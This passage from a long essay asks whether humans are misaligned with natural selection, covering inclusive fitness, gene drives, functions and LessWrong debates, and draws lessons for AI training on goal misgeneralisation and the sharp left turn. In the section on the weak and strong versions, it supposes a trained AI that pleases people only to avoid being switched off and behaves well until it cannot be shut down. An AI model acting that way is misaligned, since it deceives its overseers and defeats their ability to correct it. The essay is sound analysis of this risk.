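In a population where everyone has the same z, a slight increase in one's own z reduces one's own fitness by 1 + 5z per unit of increase and raises a neighbour's by 5(1 − z). When nobody sacrifices themselves, the loss is 1 and half of the neighbour's gain is 2.5, so selection favours more sacrifice. Selection stops favouring more sacrifice when 2.5 × (1 − z) = 1 + 5z, which gives z = 0.2.

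At that point, the average number of offspring is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times what it would be without any sacrifice. Evolution does not stop at z = 0.4, where the population would do best (1.8 times), or at z = 0, where each individual would leave the most offspring of its own.

The effect on inclusive fitness correctly predicted the direction of evolution at every step, but it is exactly zero where evolution stops. It behaves like the slope of a hill, not its height, so Lehmann and Rousset say it can't itself be what organisms maximise. They do find a function that acts as the height in this model, the awkward one mentioned in the discussion of frequency dependence, but it isn't inclusive fitness.

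### The defenders' answer

Andy Gardner, who defends the general rule, thinks this criticism misses how biologists use the idea of maximising. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019), he writes that evolutionary biologists know no trait is ever truly at its optimum, but that they need an optimum to make predictions, and an optimum makes sense only if there is an agent with a goal. On his account, the theory identifies the agent as the individual organism and its goal as inclusive fitness, without predicting that organisms are perfectly adapted.

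He compares the goal to other useful fictions. Ecologists who study rabbit populations work with fractions of a rabbit, and nobody objects as long as the predictions are good. People are also better at reasoning about agents than about genotype frequencies, so thinking of animals as agents helps biologists notice patterns they would otherwise miss.

Birch and Okasha say that studies of microbes, insects and vertebrates have amply confirmed the basic prediction, that organisms direct costly help towards relatives. They also explain that inclusive fitness suits this role better than a plain count of offspring because it includes only effects that the organism causes, while the count includes offspring that result from help it had no control over. A biologist can therefore usefully ask what an organism should do to increase its inclusive fitness. Stuart West and Gardner argued in 2013 that inclusive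 fitness is the key to understanding social evolution.

This is a good defence of a research method, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what evolution was optimising. Gardner allows biologists to explain the same trait in terms of more than one agent. He thinks that a white blood cell engulfing a bacterium can be viewed as a cell maximising its own inclusive fitness or as part of a whole body's response to infection, and that both views are valid because they make the same predictions. A goal that biologists assign because it predicts well can still fairly describe what organisms are adapted for, but its success in predicting who helps whom doesn't show how close any trait is to a maximum.

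Another approach is to derive the goal instead of assuming it. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) worked out what individuals in a population divided into local patches would appear to pursue once no mutant could invade. That goal combines an individual's own payoff, the payoff its group would get if everyone acted as it does, and rivalry with its neighbours.

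The pair game with the bonus of 6 shows why the goal needs a term for "if everyone did the same". Suppose the goal gives half the weight to the number of offspring an organism has when its partner doesn't help, and half to the number it would have if its partner acted as it does. Helping then scores ½ × 6 + ½ × 16 = 11 and not helping scores 10, which matches what selection favours. The game has no local rivalry, so the term for that drops out. An organism with this goal would seem to consider what would happen if its relatives made the same choice.

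This goal differs from the relatedness-weighted sum that most people mean by "inclusive fitness". In the working-paper version, Alger, Lehmann and Weibull write that what is really maximised is invasion fitness at the level of genes, and their first broad conclusion is that individuals have no simple and general goal function.

### Whose goal it would be

The genes in one body don't all gain equally when its relatives reproduce. Grafen treats this as following directly from the logic of inclusive fitness. Most human genes are on the autosomes, the chromosomes that both sexes carry in pairs, but some are on the X or Y chromosome and a few are in the mitochondria, which only mothers pass on. A man with three daughters and no sons has passed on autosomes and his X chromosome to each daughter, but has not passed on his Y chromosome or his mitochondria.

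A woman's genes also differ in their relatedness to her siblings. For a gene on her X chromosome, relatedness is 3/4 to a full sister and 1/4 to a full brother, while for her autosomal genes it is 1/2 to both. If she could give a brother 3 extra children by having 1 fewer herself, Hamilton's rule would favour this for the autosomal genes (½ × 3 = 1.5 > 1) but not for the X-linked ones (¼ × 3 = 0.75 < 1).

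Selection can favour opposite effects even in two copies of the same gene if their effects depend on which parent they came from, which biologists call genomic imprinting. For example, a child might be able to help a half-sibling who has the same mother but a different father. The child's maternal copy has a relatedness of 1/2 to the half-sibling, and the paternal copy has a relatedness of 0. With the same benefit of 3 and cost of 1, the maternal copy gains 0.5 from helping and the paternal copy loses 1.

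Gardner thinks such conflicts are easiest to understand if we treat each physical piece of DNA as a small agent with its own inclusive fitness. This agent differs from Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene", which is an allele, a type with copies in many bodies. Only an individual copy can have come from a mother or a father. On Gardner's view, the organism is one of several agents whose goals mostly coincide.

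Grafen expects the largest group of genes with a shared interest to win most conflicts, both because complicated organs need many genes and because large groups tend to evolve ways to silence small ones. He concludes that humans have essentially the same goal as their autosomes. This is plausible for an eye or a brain, which depends on many genes, but it only describes which group usually wins, and some genes on the losing side still do well.

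### A gene that spreads at its carriers' expense

The clearest conflicts come from genes that raise their own chance of being passed on, as gene drives do. Grafen's links assume that a parent's two alleles are equally likely to be passed on. The t haplotype in house mice is an exception. Males with one copy of this stretch of chromosome pass it on to far more than half of their young, yet in many of its variants, embryos with two copies die.

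An invented example shows the same pattern. Suppose male carriers pass the cheating allele to 90% of their offspring, female carriers pass it to the usual 50%, one copy does no harm, and two copies kill the embryo. While the allele is rare, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 each generation. If 1% of adults carry it at the start, about half do after 16 generations. The share of carriers settles at two thirds, and the allele then kills one embryo in five.

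At that point a third of all eggs contain the cheating allele, so we can work out what happens to 100 embryos fathered by a carrier.

| Of 100 embryos | With cheating | With fair transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 30 | 17 |
| Survive with a cheating allele from the father | 60 | 33 |
| Survive without one from the father | 10 | 50 |
| Total survivors | 70 | 83 |

Biased inheritance nearly doubles the number of survivors that get the allele from their father, but it leaves him with 13 fewer surviving offspring per 100 embryos. Selection spreads the allele even though his inclusive fitness falls by any ordinary count, since none of his relatives gains anything to offset the loss.

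The rest of his genes also do worse. An allele on another chromosome reaches half of his surviving offspring, which is 35 with cheating and about 42 without. So selection would favour a mutation elsewhere in the genome that restored fair transmission, as we would expect from Grafen's account of large and small groups of genes. Until one appears, selection pushes two sets of the father's genes in opposite directions.

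### What the phrase can mean for humans

The claim that humans were optimised for inclusive fitness is best supported when read as a claim about alleles. Among our ancestors, an allele tended to spread when its effects on its carriers' reproduction, plus its effects on their relatives' reproduction weighted by relatedness, were better than those of its rivals. This is most accurate for alleles that have small, roughly additive effects on fitness and are transmitted fairly. A somewhat stronger reading, following Gardner, treats inclusive fitness as the goal that best predicts how human bodies and behaviour are organised.

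Neither reading implies that humans ever came close to a maximum, or that the average person's inclusive fitness rose over time. The argument from evolution is also about behaviour such as friendship, status-seeking and care for children, where costs and benefits are least likely to be additive. For example, hunting in a group of five may be worth far more than five times as much as hunting alone.

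Hamilton's definition changes what counts as falling short. A childless woman whose help allows her sister to raise two more children has done as well by his count as if she had raised one child herself. Nieces and nephews who would have been raised without her help don't count for her. People who have fewer children than they could, and whose relatives don't have more as a result, still fall short.

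In point 16, Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, that the target was exact and simple. Hamilton's rule is simple to write down, and its general form is exact. But in the pair game, nobody could calculate the exact rule's cost and benefit without knowing how many others were helping. The simple version, with a fixed cost and benefit, gave the wrong answer.

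## Whether humans can be misaligned with a process that has no goals

Biologists have found no quantity that selection always increases. Mean fitness can fall, some models have no fixed score for types, and the costs and benefits in the exact form of Hamilton's rule change as the population changes. Nobody disputes that selection is at least the change in allele frequencies that happens because carriers of some alleles leave more offspring than carriers of others. If selection is nothing more than that, it's hard to see what humans could be misaligned with. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, the dialogue between TekhneMakre and Cannell, concludes, "We can never be misaligned with it, it's just what's happening."

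### What the bare description leaves out

Even a bare description of natural selection includes a direction. In the stickleback ponds, the low-plated allele became more common because fish that carried it survived more often, and biologists could measure how fast it spread. But an objective usually involves more than a direction.

An objective usually has a unit. Suppose that in one generation an allele of one gene rises from 1% to 2% of that gene's copies, while an allele of a second gene falls from 51% to 50%, and one woman carries both. In percentage points, the gain and the loss are equal. In terms of growth, the first allele has doubled and the second has shrunk by about a fiftieth. Nothing about selection makes either measure correct, because alleles of different genes don't compete for the same places in the genome.

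Selection has no time horizon either. Suppose an allele starts at 10% and the ratio of its carriers to everyone else grows by 10% per generation. After 20 generations, it has reached about 43%. Selection then eliminates it when a drought kills every carrier. Whether the allele did well depends on when we measure, and nothing in the process determines when that should be.

The pair game from the discussion of Hamilton's rule shows that selection can have a direction at each step without ranking the possible outcomes. With the smaller bonus, helping spreads if more than a third of the population helps and disappears if fewer do. A population that starts with 40% helpers ends up with only helpers, and one that starts with 30% ends up with none. We might prefer the all-helper result, where each member has 13 offspring instead of 10, but selection moves the second population away from it at every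 step.

### One history, several objectives

The bare description also can't be used to judge circumstances that have never come up. Two criteria can both fit the history, because they give the same winner in every past case, and still give different winners in the next one. Here are three criteria that someone might read into human evolution, applied to some possible futures.

| Possible future | Copies of human DNA | People with the inherited traits | How long the line lasts |
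|---|---|---|---|
| People replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that carries the same traits | None | As many as before | As long as before |
| The last human dies and leaves freezers full of human cells | Very many | None | It has ended |
| Ten million people live on for a billion years | Few at any one time | Few at any one time | Extremely long |

The record doesn't fit all three equally well. Every living species comes from a line that lasted, which makes persistence seem to fit perfectly. But as the shading plants example showed, selection can favour an allele that leads to extinction, so persistence describes the survivors' ancestry better than it describes the process. The record also counts against stray copies of DNA, since organisms don't fill their cells with spare genomes.

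The narrower choice between "more descendants with this DNA" and "more descendants with these traits" is harder to settle. Until now, both have favored the same variants, because human children inherited traits through DNA. Suppose an artificial molecule replaces DNA because people who carry it are healthier and have more children. The artificial version of an allele has driven the DNA version extinct if the two count as separate types, but if they count as one type, its share hasn't changed. The equations of population genetics work either way, because they start from a list of types and don't determine what belongs on it.

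Reinforcement learning, in which a program trains an agent by rewarding some of its actions, has a similar ambiguity. The rewards given in training are compatible with many rules for situations that didn't occur in training. AI developers can at least run the reward code on a new situation or say what they meant it to reward. Nobody wrote a reward function for human evolution or intended one, so neither way of extending the record, to DNA alone or to any carrier of inheritance, is the correct one.

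A similar puzzle arises with frogs. A frog's tongue shoots out at small dark moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, so it is unclear whether selection favoured catching flies or catching small dark moving things. According to Evolving Thoughts' *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue roughly that since we can't say which, we can't say that selection acts on particular traits at all. The blog calls this childish, if it really is their argument, because the difficulty lies in our descriptions rather than in the frogs.

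Sober's distinction between selection of a property and selection for it resolves part of the puzzle. If half the specks over the pond had been drifting seeds that frogs can't digest, frogs would still have spread their alleles because of the flies they swallowed. So there was selection for catching food. If flies were the only digestible specks, it remains open whether there was selection for catching flies or for catching any digestible speck. The history of selection rules out many objectives but leaves several that differ only in situations that never occurred.

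### Traits that can fail

We say that a diseased heart fails to serve its purpose, without thinking that anyone designed hearts. If that makes sense, a process without goals can produce things that have purposes and fail to fulfill them.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, says Larry Wright's 1973 article decisively reoriented philosophers' debate about functions. Wright's central idea is that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. *Function and Teleology*, a handbook chapter, gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they can clear water. Hearts both pump blood and make a throbbing sound, but pumping is their function because hearts exist because they pumped blood.

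In biology, this becomes the selected-effects theory, which assigns functions to traits without requiring anyone to want anything. In the philosopher Buller's formulation, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in its evolutionary history, it was selected because it had produced that effect.

Ruth Millikan worked out a broader version in a 1984 book and defended it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did something, and it exists partly because they did it. Since the definition depends on what those earlier things did, a copy keeps its function even when it can't perform it. A diseased heart is still for pumping, a defective can opener is still for opening cans, and a mating display is still for attracting a mate when no mate comes. Clouds have the role of making rain in an account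 of the water cycle, but they have no proper function, so they can't fail to perform one.

Her definition implies that if scattered molecules happened to come together as an exact double of you, the double's heart would pump, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart wouldn't have been copied from anything. Many people find this absurd, but Millikan accepts it. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the usual marks of gold without being gold.

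Other critics pointed out that William Harvey described the function of the heart long before anyone knew about natural selection, so he can't have meant anything about selection. Millikan replies that she is proposing what functions turn out to be, much as chemists found out what water is, rather than analysing what people mean by "function". She also praises Karen Neander for defending the historical account as an analysis of the concept.

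The theory's most useful feature for the argument from evolution is that it separates working traits from broken ones. Bourrat (2021) lists this among the things philosophers want from the theory, along with an explanation of why organisms have one trait and not another. The theory gives us a standard, based on history alone, that human bodies and minds can fail to meet.

### Contraception and desires that work

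LessWrong's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes two people who meet in a bar, have sex with a condom and go their separate ways. It uses the example to distinguish things that the word "purpose" conflates. The two people had their own intentions, while the main effect of their evening was to keep the bar, the hotel and the condom manufacturer in business. Neither has much to do with the patterns of reproduction 50,000 years ago that explain why their brains behave this way.

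Has anything in these two people failed? Their ancestors' sexual desire led to sex, which led to conception and to children who inherited the alleles for that desire. All of these effects help to explain why people have the desire, so on the selected-effects theory its functions include producing sex and, through sex, producing children. On this occasion it produces sex but not children.

But the couple's desire works as it did in their ancestors. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that our brains don't check whether sex is likely to lead to reproduction before they let us enjoy it, and they never did. Like the mating display that attracts nobody, and unlike the diseased heart, the desire does its part, but something outside it prevents the later effects.

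Unlike in the case of the mating display, the couple prevented those effects on purpose. Millikan argues that conscious purposes also have proper functions, which match their contents. An intention gets its function from the system that produces it, because that system's own function is to get things done by forming intentions. So the couple's plan to avoid a pregnancy has the function of avoiding one, and it fulfills that function even though one function of their desire goes unfulfilled.

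Selected-effects theory doesn't rank a person's functions against each other. We could combine them into a single purpose for the whole person, but we would have to decide how much each one counts. The obvious choice is to weight each function by its effect on reproduction. That would assume that fitness is the standard in order to show that people fall short of it. The theory therefore supports the claim that human traits have purposes without a purposeful maker, but not the claim that a healthy person who chooses to have no children is malfunctioning.

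It also isn't really what proponents of the argument from evolution have in mind. They worry that an AI system will work very well towards something else, as the couple's planning does, not that it will break.

### Three relations called misalignment

People use the word "misaligned" for at least three relations, which can all be illustrated with a dog kennel. A breeder wants dogs that are fond of children. She writes a rule telling her assistant to keep the puppies that walk up to a child in a test. The assistant is too lazy to run the test and instead keeps the puppies that reach the feeding gate first. After many generations, the dogs are very keen on food and have no interest in children.

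| What we compare with the dogs' wants | In the kennel | In natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's values | The breeder wants dogs that like children | No maker |
| A written criterion | Keep puppies that approach a child | None |
| What decided which variants stayed | Reaching the gate first | Differences in reproduction |

The dogs are misaligned with the breeder in the everyday sense because she has goals they don't share, and they let her down if they bite a child.

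They are also misaligned with the rule. A written rule applies to new cases, even though it can't be disappointed. If the breeder died, her heirs could still apply her test to any puppy. Similarly, in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, the programmers reward the agent for reaching a door, and that rule still clearly applies in a maze with blue doors.

The assistant's actual practice is a selection criterion, and it's the only one of the three that affected which puppies were bred. The dogs fit it fairly well, but not completely. If their food is moved elsewhere, they will ignore the gate, even though they were selected for reaching it. Only this last relation, between animals and the criterion used to select them, could hold between humans and natural selection, and it requires neither goals nor a rule.

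### TekhneMakre's change of mind

TekhneMakre reached this relation after conceding part of an argument with Cannell. Before their dialogue, TekhneMakre would have vaguely agreed that humans are misaligned with "evolution's utility function". (A utility function ranks possible outcomes by how good they are.) On rereading their own earlier comments, TekhneMakre found that they had mostly used phrases like "evolution promotes", but had let other people's talk of a utility function pass.

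In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre comes to agree with Cannell that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, but for a different reason. Cannell thinks humans score well by evolution's standard, whereas TekhneMakre thinks evolution can't have a standard for the world as a whole, because it doesn't plan ahead or design anything with a strategy in mind.

TekhneMakre illustrates the point with a program that searches for chip layouts with low delay. The program optimises, since its layouts are far better than random ones, but it has no goals about anything beyond the chip, including what happens to the world once someone builds it. TekhneMakre uses the term "agent-utility function" only for goals about the long-run future that belong to something able to pursue them strategically. Humans arguably have a complicated one, which might include the hope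 for a flourishing civilisation spread across galaxies. Developers want an AI system to share goals of this kind, but evolution has no such goals.

The replacement is selection-misalignment, which occurs when a powerful process selects for X and produces a general, strategic optimizer that pursues Y, which doesn't look like X. Y was a good stand-in for X while the process was running, but under new conditions the two diverge, and the optimizer sacrifices X for Y. "Values-misaligned" then covers only cases in which one agent makes another that later violates its maker's goals. On these definitions, humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage but can't be values-misaligned with any kind of evolution.

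To apply the definition, we only have to know what people are trying to do. Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* tests this with a thought experiment in which someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and pictures with a module that does the same job for your fitness by calculation, only better. If you worry that the change would make you less attractive to potential partners, they will adjust your attractiveness to compensate. A person who was trying to maximise fitness would accept. Most people would refuse, and their refusal would not be based on an estimate of how many grandchildren they would gain or lose.

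Selection-misalignment, like Millikan's functions, depends on history. An exact double of you, made by accident, would turn down the same offer for the same reasons, but it wouldn't be selection-misaligned, because nothing selected it. So the term connects what people want with how they came to exist, without adding any new fact about human psychology. This connection makes the human case relevant to other selection processes.

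The definition still needs a value for X. A second commenter on the dialogue complains that "inclusive genetic fitness" merges the inclusive fitness of individuals with the frequency of alleles. This commenter also finds it unsurprising that people don't want to spread their genes, since alleles become common by building bodies that behave in useful ways, and the bodies don't need to know about it. That seems right, and it suggests that the gap between X and Y is much older than humans. A fox wants rabbits and presumably doesn't want descendants. TekhneMakre's definition leaves out foxes only because they aren't general strategic optimizers. The gap rarely matters for foxes, because they can't rebuild the world to contain more of what they like.

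### Whether a direction is a utility function

Cannell argues that evolution has a utility function. He points to evolutionary algorithms, programs that copy and mutate candidate solutions. Their designer chooses a fitness function, which determines how many offspring each candidate gets, and the algorithms clearly optimize for it. In nature, physics takes the place of the fitness function. Cannell defines an optimization process as anything that uses energy to push a population of replicators away from randomness, and its utility function as the direction of that push. For genetic evolution, this direction is fitness in the current environment.

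He also proposes a way to measure how much optimization has taken place. If we had a model that could predict the fitness of any genotype, we could greatly compress the record of all the DNA that has ever existed. Random sequences wouldn't compress, so the amount of compression would show how far selection had shaped life.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution is only noise, but TekhneMakre wasn't claiming that. A compressible record shows a strong direction at each step. The question is whether those directions add up to a ranking, and the circle of types from the discussion of frequency dependence shows that they need not. If each replacement counted as a gain in utility, the population would return to its starting point with more utility than it started with, so the same state would have two different utilities.

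In other cases, successive steps of selection do keep raising a single score. The nesting birds moved towards types that raise more young, so Cannell could fairly call the number of young raised a utility function for that model. The same is true of evolutionary algorithms with a fixed fitness function, because their designer has written the function down. Cannell is therefore right about his own examples, but probably not about human social life.

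The same gap affects his suggestion for measuring alignment in principle. He would compare how evolution's utility function and the brain's score possible worlds, giving credit wherever both scores are high or both are low. He turned to population size because a brain's goals are too complex for this. But the calculation also needs a score from evolution for every possible world, and a direction gives us only the next step from worlds that have actually occurred.

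The disagreement is partly about what "utility function" means. Evolution has one if the term can mean a local direction, which changes with the environment. If a utility function has to rank long-run futures, TekhneMakre is right that evolution has none. The local meaning is enough for the argument from evolution if the argument is only that a process favoured X at each step and produced an agent that pursues Y. Concluding that the human future will be a catastrophe by evolution's standard would require a ranking of long-run futures.

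### A designer called Ev

We can test what a goal would add by imagining that evolution has one. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod, clever but not all-knowing, who set out a hundred thousand years ago to make humans with high inclusive fitness. Sotala pointed out to Byrnes that this goal isn't quite coherent for a whole species, because inclusive fitness is relative and its average never changes. Ev therefore aims for each human to be near a local maximum of their own fitness, given how everyone else behaves.

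Ev gives humans a powerful ability to learn during their lives, and innate drives to guide the learning. She doesn't want them to injure themselves, so she makes injuries painful. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she makes sweet things rewarding, especially to people who are hungry. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until they do well, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

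Much of what she finds would surprise her. People care intensely about the position of Jupiter or particular tattoos. They have altered drives they didn't like, with drugs that reduce hunger or prevent pregnancy. The taste for sweetness has led to ice cream, and the drive to explore has led people to explore video games indoors. Her humans never had fitness as an explicit goal, which hardly mattered while their options were few but began to matter a great deal when they could remake their surroundings.

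Byrnes calls "Is Ev disappointed?" a stupid question because Ev is fictional, and we can give her any of several goals that would have led her to design the same ancient humans. He mentions fitness counted in DNA specifically and fitness counted in any nucleic acid (the family of molecules that includes DNA), and others are easy to add.

| Ev's goal | Her view of widespread contraception | Her view of people replacing their DNA with another nucleic acid |
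|---|---|---|
| Each person near their own maximum fitness, counted in DNA | A failure | A disaster |
| The same, counted in any nucleic acid | A failure | Fine, perhaps welcome |
| A large human population | No problem so far | Fine |
| People who eat, love and look after their children | Mostly fine | Fine |

The people in every row have the same drives, use the same contraception and leave the same number of children. A supporter of Sotala's view would tend to imagine the bottom row, in which the drives Ev installed still work and she has what she wanted. Cannell's population argument fits the row above it. Much of the dispute over whether humans are a success or a failure is about which row to use. Further research on ancient humans could not settle that question, because every row fits them.

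If blind selection had produced the same drives without Ev, nobody would be disappointed, so the result would not be a failure. The rest of the explanation would be the same. The drives tracked fitness in the conditions that shaped them, people became able to change those conditions, and nothing in their minds kept them aimed at fitness when they did. A goal determines whether the outcome is bad for someone, but it doesn't help explain how the drives stopped tracking fitness.

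Byrnes also imagines that Ev has done this many times, designing wasps and trees and checking on each after 5,000 generations. She is sometimes surprised, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived, and less often because the animals changed their own environment, for instance by digging so many holes that they altered the soil. Humans have surprised her most. This suggests that how far a creature diverges depends on how much it can change its own circumstances.

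Besides having a goal, Ev differs from selection in that she can think ahead, so she can fail to foresee something, while selection makes no predictions at all. *The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it, so evolution in a kennel or a laboratory is less typical than evolution in a pond. Byrnes considers the objection that Ev must be rather stupid, since she could have predicted many of her surprises. For example, if she made sweet things rewarding and then let people invent new foods, she might have expected ice cream. He hopes that people who build advanced AI will do better than she did, but adds that hindsight makes her mistakes look easier to avoid than they were.

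## What the comparison still shows about training AI systems

Unlike Byrnes's imaginary Ev, AI developers are real and have goals, so a trained system can fall short of what they wanted. How much can they learn from human evolution about when this will happen? Sotala came to think that people use the human case to support two different claims. He admitted that his original post had muddled them, then separated them in a reply to leogao.

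### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version starts from the observation that people still act on drives whose effects on fitness have changed. The reason a process favoured a drive doesn't determine the drive's later effects. So a developer who trains a system to do X in one setting has no particular reason to expect it to do X in a very different one. Sotala doesn't object to this.

The strong version holds that human behaviour no longer resembles what selection favoured at all, and that this gives us good reason to expect a trained AI to depart unrecognisably from its developers' aims. Sotala rejects this, partly because most people still want what their ancestors wanted. He cites a 2022 poll in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so 78% had or wanted them. He also thinks the strong version needs selection to have optimised consistently for a single thing. If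 it didn't, the variety in what people now pursue could reflect the variety in what selection favoured.

The weak version still holds if selection has no fixed objective because, like selection-misalignment, it requires only a criterion that determined which variants stayed. The strong version is harder to defend. It is a claim about the size of a gap, and selection provides no ranking of long-run outcomes that would make the human one a catastrophe.

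leogao thinks the weak version is all anyone needs. Drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. With breathing, the drive and the behaviour are practically the same thing. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out for themselves what to do, so they can lead to entirely new actions when the facts change. For most of history nobody could have eradicated a disease. Then, very suddenly by evolutionary standards, people learned to make vaccines in bulk, set up international organisations and eliminated smallpox, without any new drive having to evolve first.

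The same could happen with a worse drive. Suppose training produces a system that wants to make tiny metal squiggles and pleases people only because they would otherwise switch it off. It would behave well until people could no longer switch it off, but its drive would not have changed.

Sotala accepts that old drives can produce new behaviour, but he doubts that this amounts to a sharp left turn. If you told ancient people about a group that had found magic to destroy a disease for ever, they would understand the motive, and some might cheer. A warrior from a raiding tribe might despise office workers, but we can still understand the motives of characters in Homer. Sotala thinks we would generally be happy with the result if an AI system's drives carried over to new conditions that well.

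The smallpox case fits both arguments. Unchanged drives had enormous new effects, as leogao says, and most people welcomed the effects because they shared the drives. Hardly anyone would share a drive for squiggles, and the human record doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. In leogao's argument, the catastrophe comes from the system's drives and how much power it has. The argument uses evolution only to show that a system's drives can differ from the criterion that shaped them.

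### A criterion that someone wrote down

In one respect the AI case is clearer than the human one. Developers have written down a loss and can compute it, so a base objective exists on the training data. Outside that data the objective is again in doubt, because different rules can give the same loss on every training example and different losses elsewhere. One commenter on Sotala's post argues that even the training objective is less solid than it looks, because all we can verify is that training changes the network in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of examples. This resembles the spread of whatever traits do well in the current environment. Another commenter compares "we optimise for aligned models" with "evolution optimises for fitness", since both loosely describe a process that keeps whatever scores well under the conditions that actually arise.

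Alex Turner, an AI researcher, makes a related point about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In many methods, reward sets how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done, and the agent need not be trying to get it. In a simple method called REINFORCE, the update to a parameter θ is

Δθ = α × G × (d ln π / dθ),

where α is the learning rate, G is the reward that followed the action, and π is the probability that the agent gave to that action.

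Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its probability of going right is 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). At θ = 0, this probability is 50% and the slope of its logarithm is 0.5. If the agent goes right, receives a reward of 2 and has a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of going right rises to 52.5%. A reward of 1 would have raised it to about 51.2%, because the reward multiplies the learning rate.

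Rewards for things the agent never does don't enter the formula. If the agent never opens a certain door during training, the developers could have set the reward for opening it at a thousand or minus a thousand and training would have produced the same agent, so the agent can't have learned which reward they chose.

A critic of Turner's essay calls this a minor point about methods without built-in planning. An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions could work out what would bring reward without having received it. That seems right, but the agent might not act on the prediction. For example, Sotala's readers can predict that donating sperm would give them many more descendants, but almost none of them do it.

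### Whether the criterion stays the same

leogao answered Sotala's complaint that selection keeps changing what it favours with the case of AlphaGo, the program that learned Go partly by playing against versions of itself. Suppose a trap wins 70 games in 100 against early versions, which fall for it, and only 40 in 100 against later ones, which don't. Training will first make the trap more common and then make it rarer. Nobody concludes that training AlphaGo had no objective, so why conclude it about selection?

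Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning and only its tactics changed. He contrasted this with bacteria, which benefit from making a toxin and its antidote while few others do, and from dropping both once all the others are immune. He compared this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it wins consistently, then rewarding it for losing. leogao didn't see the difference, arguing that which positions are winning depends on the opponent's tactics, much as surviving and reproducing depend on the hazards around an animal, and that having more territory corresponds to having more offspring.

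leogao is right about the bacteria. Making the toxin is a tactic, like the trap, and it stops paying when rivals adapt. But Sotala is right that Go has something selection lacks. The rules of Go can score any finished game, including one between strangers a century ago, while relative fitness compares only rivals in one population. Even so, the rules score games rather than players. Three players might beat one another in a circle, as types can when fitness depends on the rest of the population. Developers can get round this by testing every version against a fixed panel of opponents, but no such panel exists for human social life.

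Many AI systems also train on a target that doesn't depend on opponents, such as the next word in a text. This makes humans a poorer example for Yudkowsky's point 16, which is about exact loss functions.

Sotala also argues that early humans weren't intelligent enough to pursue fitness explicitly, whereas developers could train an AI on one explicit goal from the start. Sotala therefore finds it odd to infer from early humans that an AI will miss its target. But training a system on a fixed goal doesn't guarantee that the system represents that goal. leogao expects that AlphaGo has many separate drives for different situations and little abstract desire to win. Sotala expects much the same, but thinks training would have pushed all those drives toward winning.

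### What selection shapes and what training shapes

The more serious difference may be what the two processes adjust. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that selection changed the genome, which sets up a brain that then learns over a lifetime. AI training adjusts the network's own parameters. On this account, the product of evolution is more like a training program than a trained model.

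Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. Nearly all of that learning disappears when the person dies, but if culture passes on even one part in 10,000, it accumulates information around 100,000 times faster than selection does. He thinks human abilities rose so suddenly because culture began to preserve some of the learning that had previously been lost.

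AI developers don't leave a comparable reserve unused. Pope points to a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation on an inner learning loop than on the outer one. Later work removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. He says that to repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose loss doesn't include the developer's aims, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and never intervene. He still thinks AI abilities could rise quickly, for instance through AI systems that do AI research, but by a different mechanism.

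The same argument limits what human behaviour can show about goals. Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs, because each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. The usual story treats them as one system that selection trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. But a difference in behaviour between two training runs doesn't show that a single trained system will behave differently when its inputs change.

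In a discussion of the essay, he described an experiment that would copy evolution properly. Developers would train a batch of models with a reward function F, score the trained models on some other measure C, adjust F so that the next batch scores better, and repeat. Evolution plays the developers' role, C is fitness, and F is the brain's rewards for sugar, sex and so on. Because a person's fitness takes decades to show, F had to reward things that come earlier. If developers then put a new batch in new surroundings and left F unchanged, they should expect the things F rewards to diverge from C. He thinks AI developers can avoid this by directly rewarding what they want.

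One reply is that the problem can arise without two levels. Even if selection had acted directly on behaviour, many different dispositions would have fitted the ancestral conditions, and most of them would have gone wrong elsewhere. Anyone who expects a network to do better needs a reason to think that training favours the dispositions that carry over well to new conditions.

Another reply to Pope is that many women who took up the pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so their brains were already trained when they first used it. Pope can correctly answer that brains keep learning throughout life, but a network that continues to learn after its release would be in a similar position.

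Byrnes avoids the objection by comparing Ev to the AI programmers, a human lifetime to a training run, and adults to the finished systems. Ev chose the brain's rewards carefully, and the results still surprised her. This matches the relation between F and C, and it applies wherever developers reward something they can measure in place of what they care about. Developers can easily reward wins at Go directly, but honesty is much harder to reward because a person has to judge each answer, and some false answers will look honest.

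Pope's argument removes much of the human case's value as evidence about how suddenly abilities grow or how far a network's goals will drift, but it does not refute the weak version. He considers a person's own learning a better guide to AI than evolution is, though he adds that being better than evolution is a very low bar.

### Mutation and gradient descent

Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. Mutation involves no such calculation. But a mathematical argument that circulated on LessWrong shows that, under some strong assumptions, mutation and selection together are equivalent to gradient descent on average.

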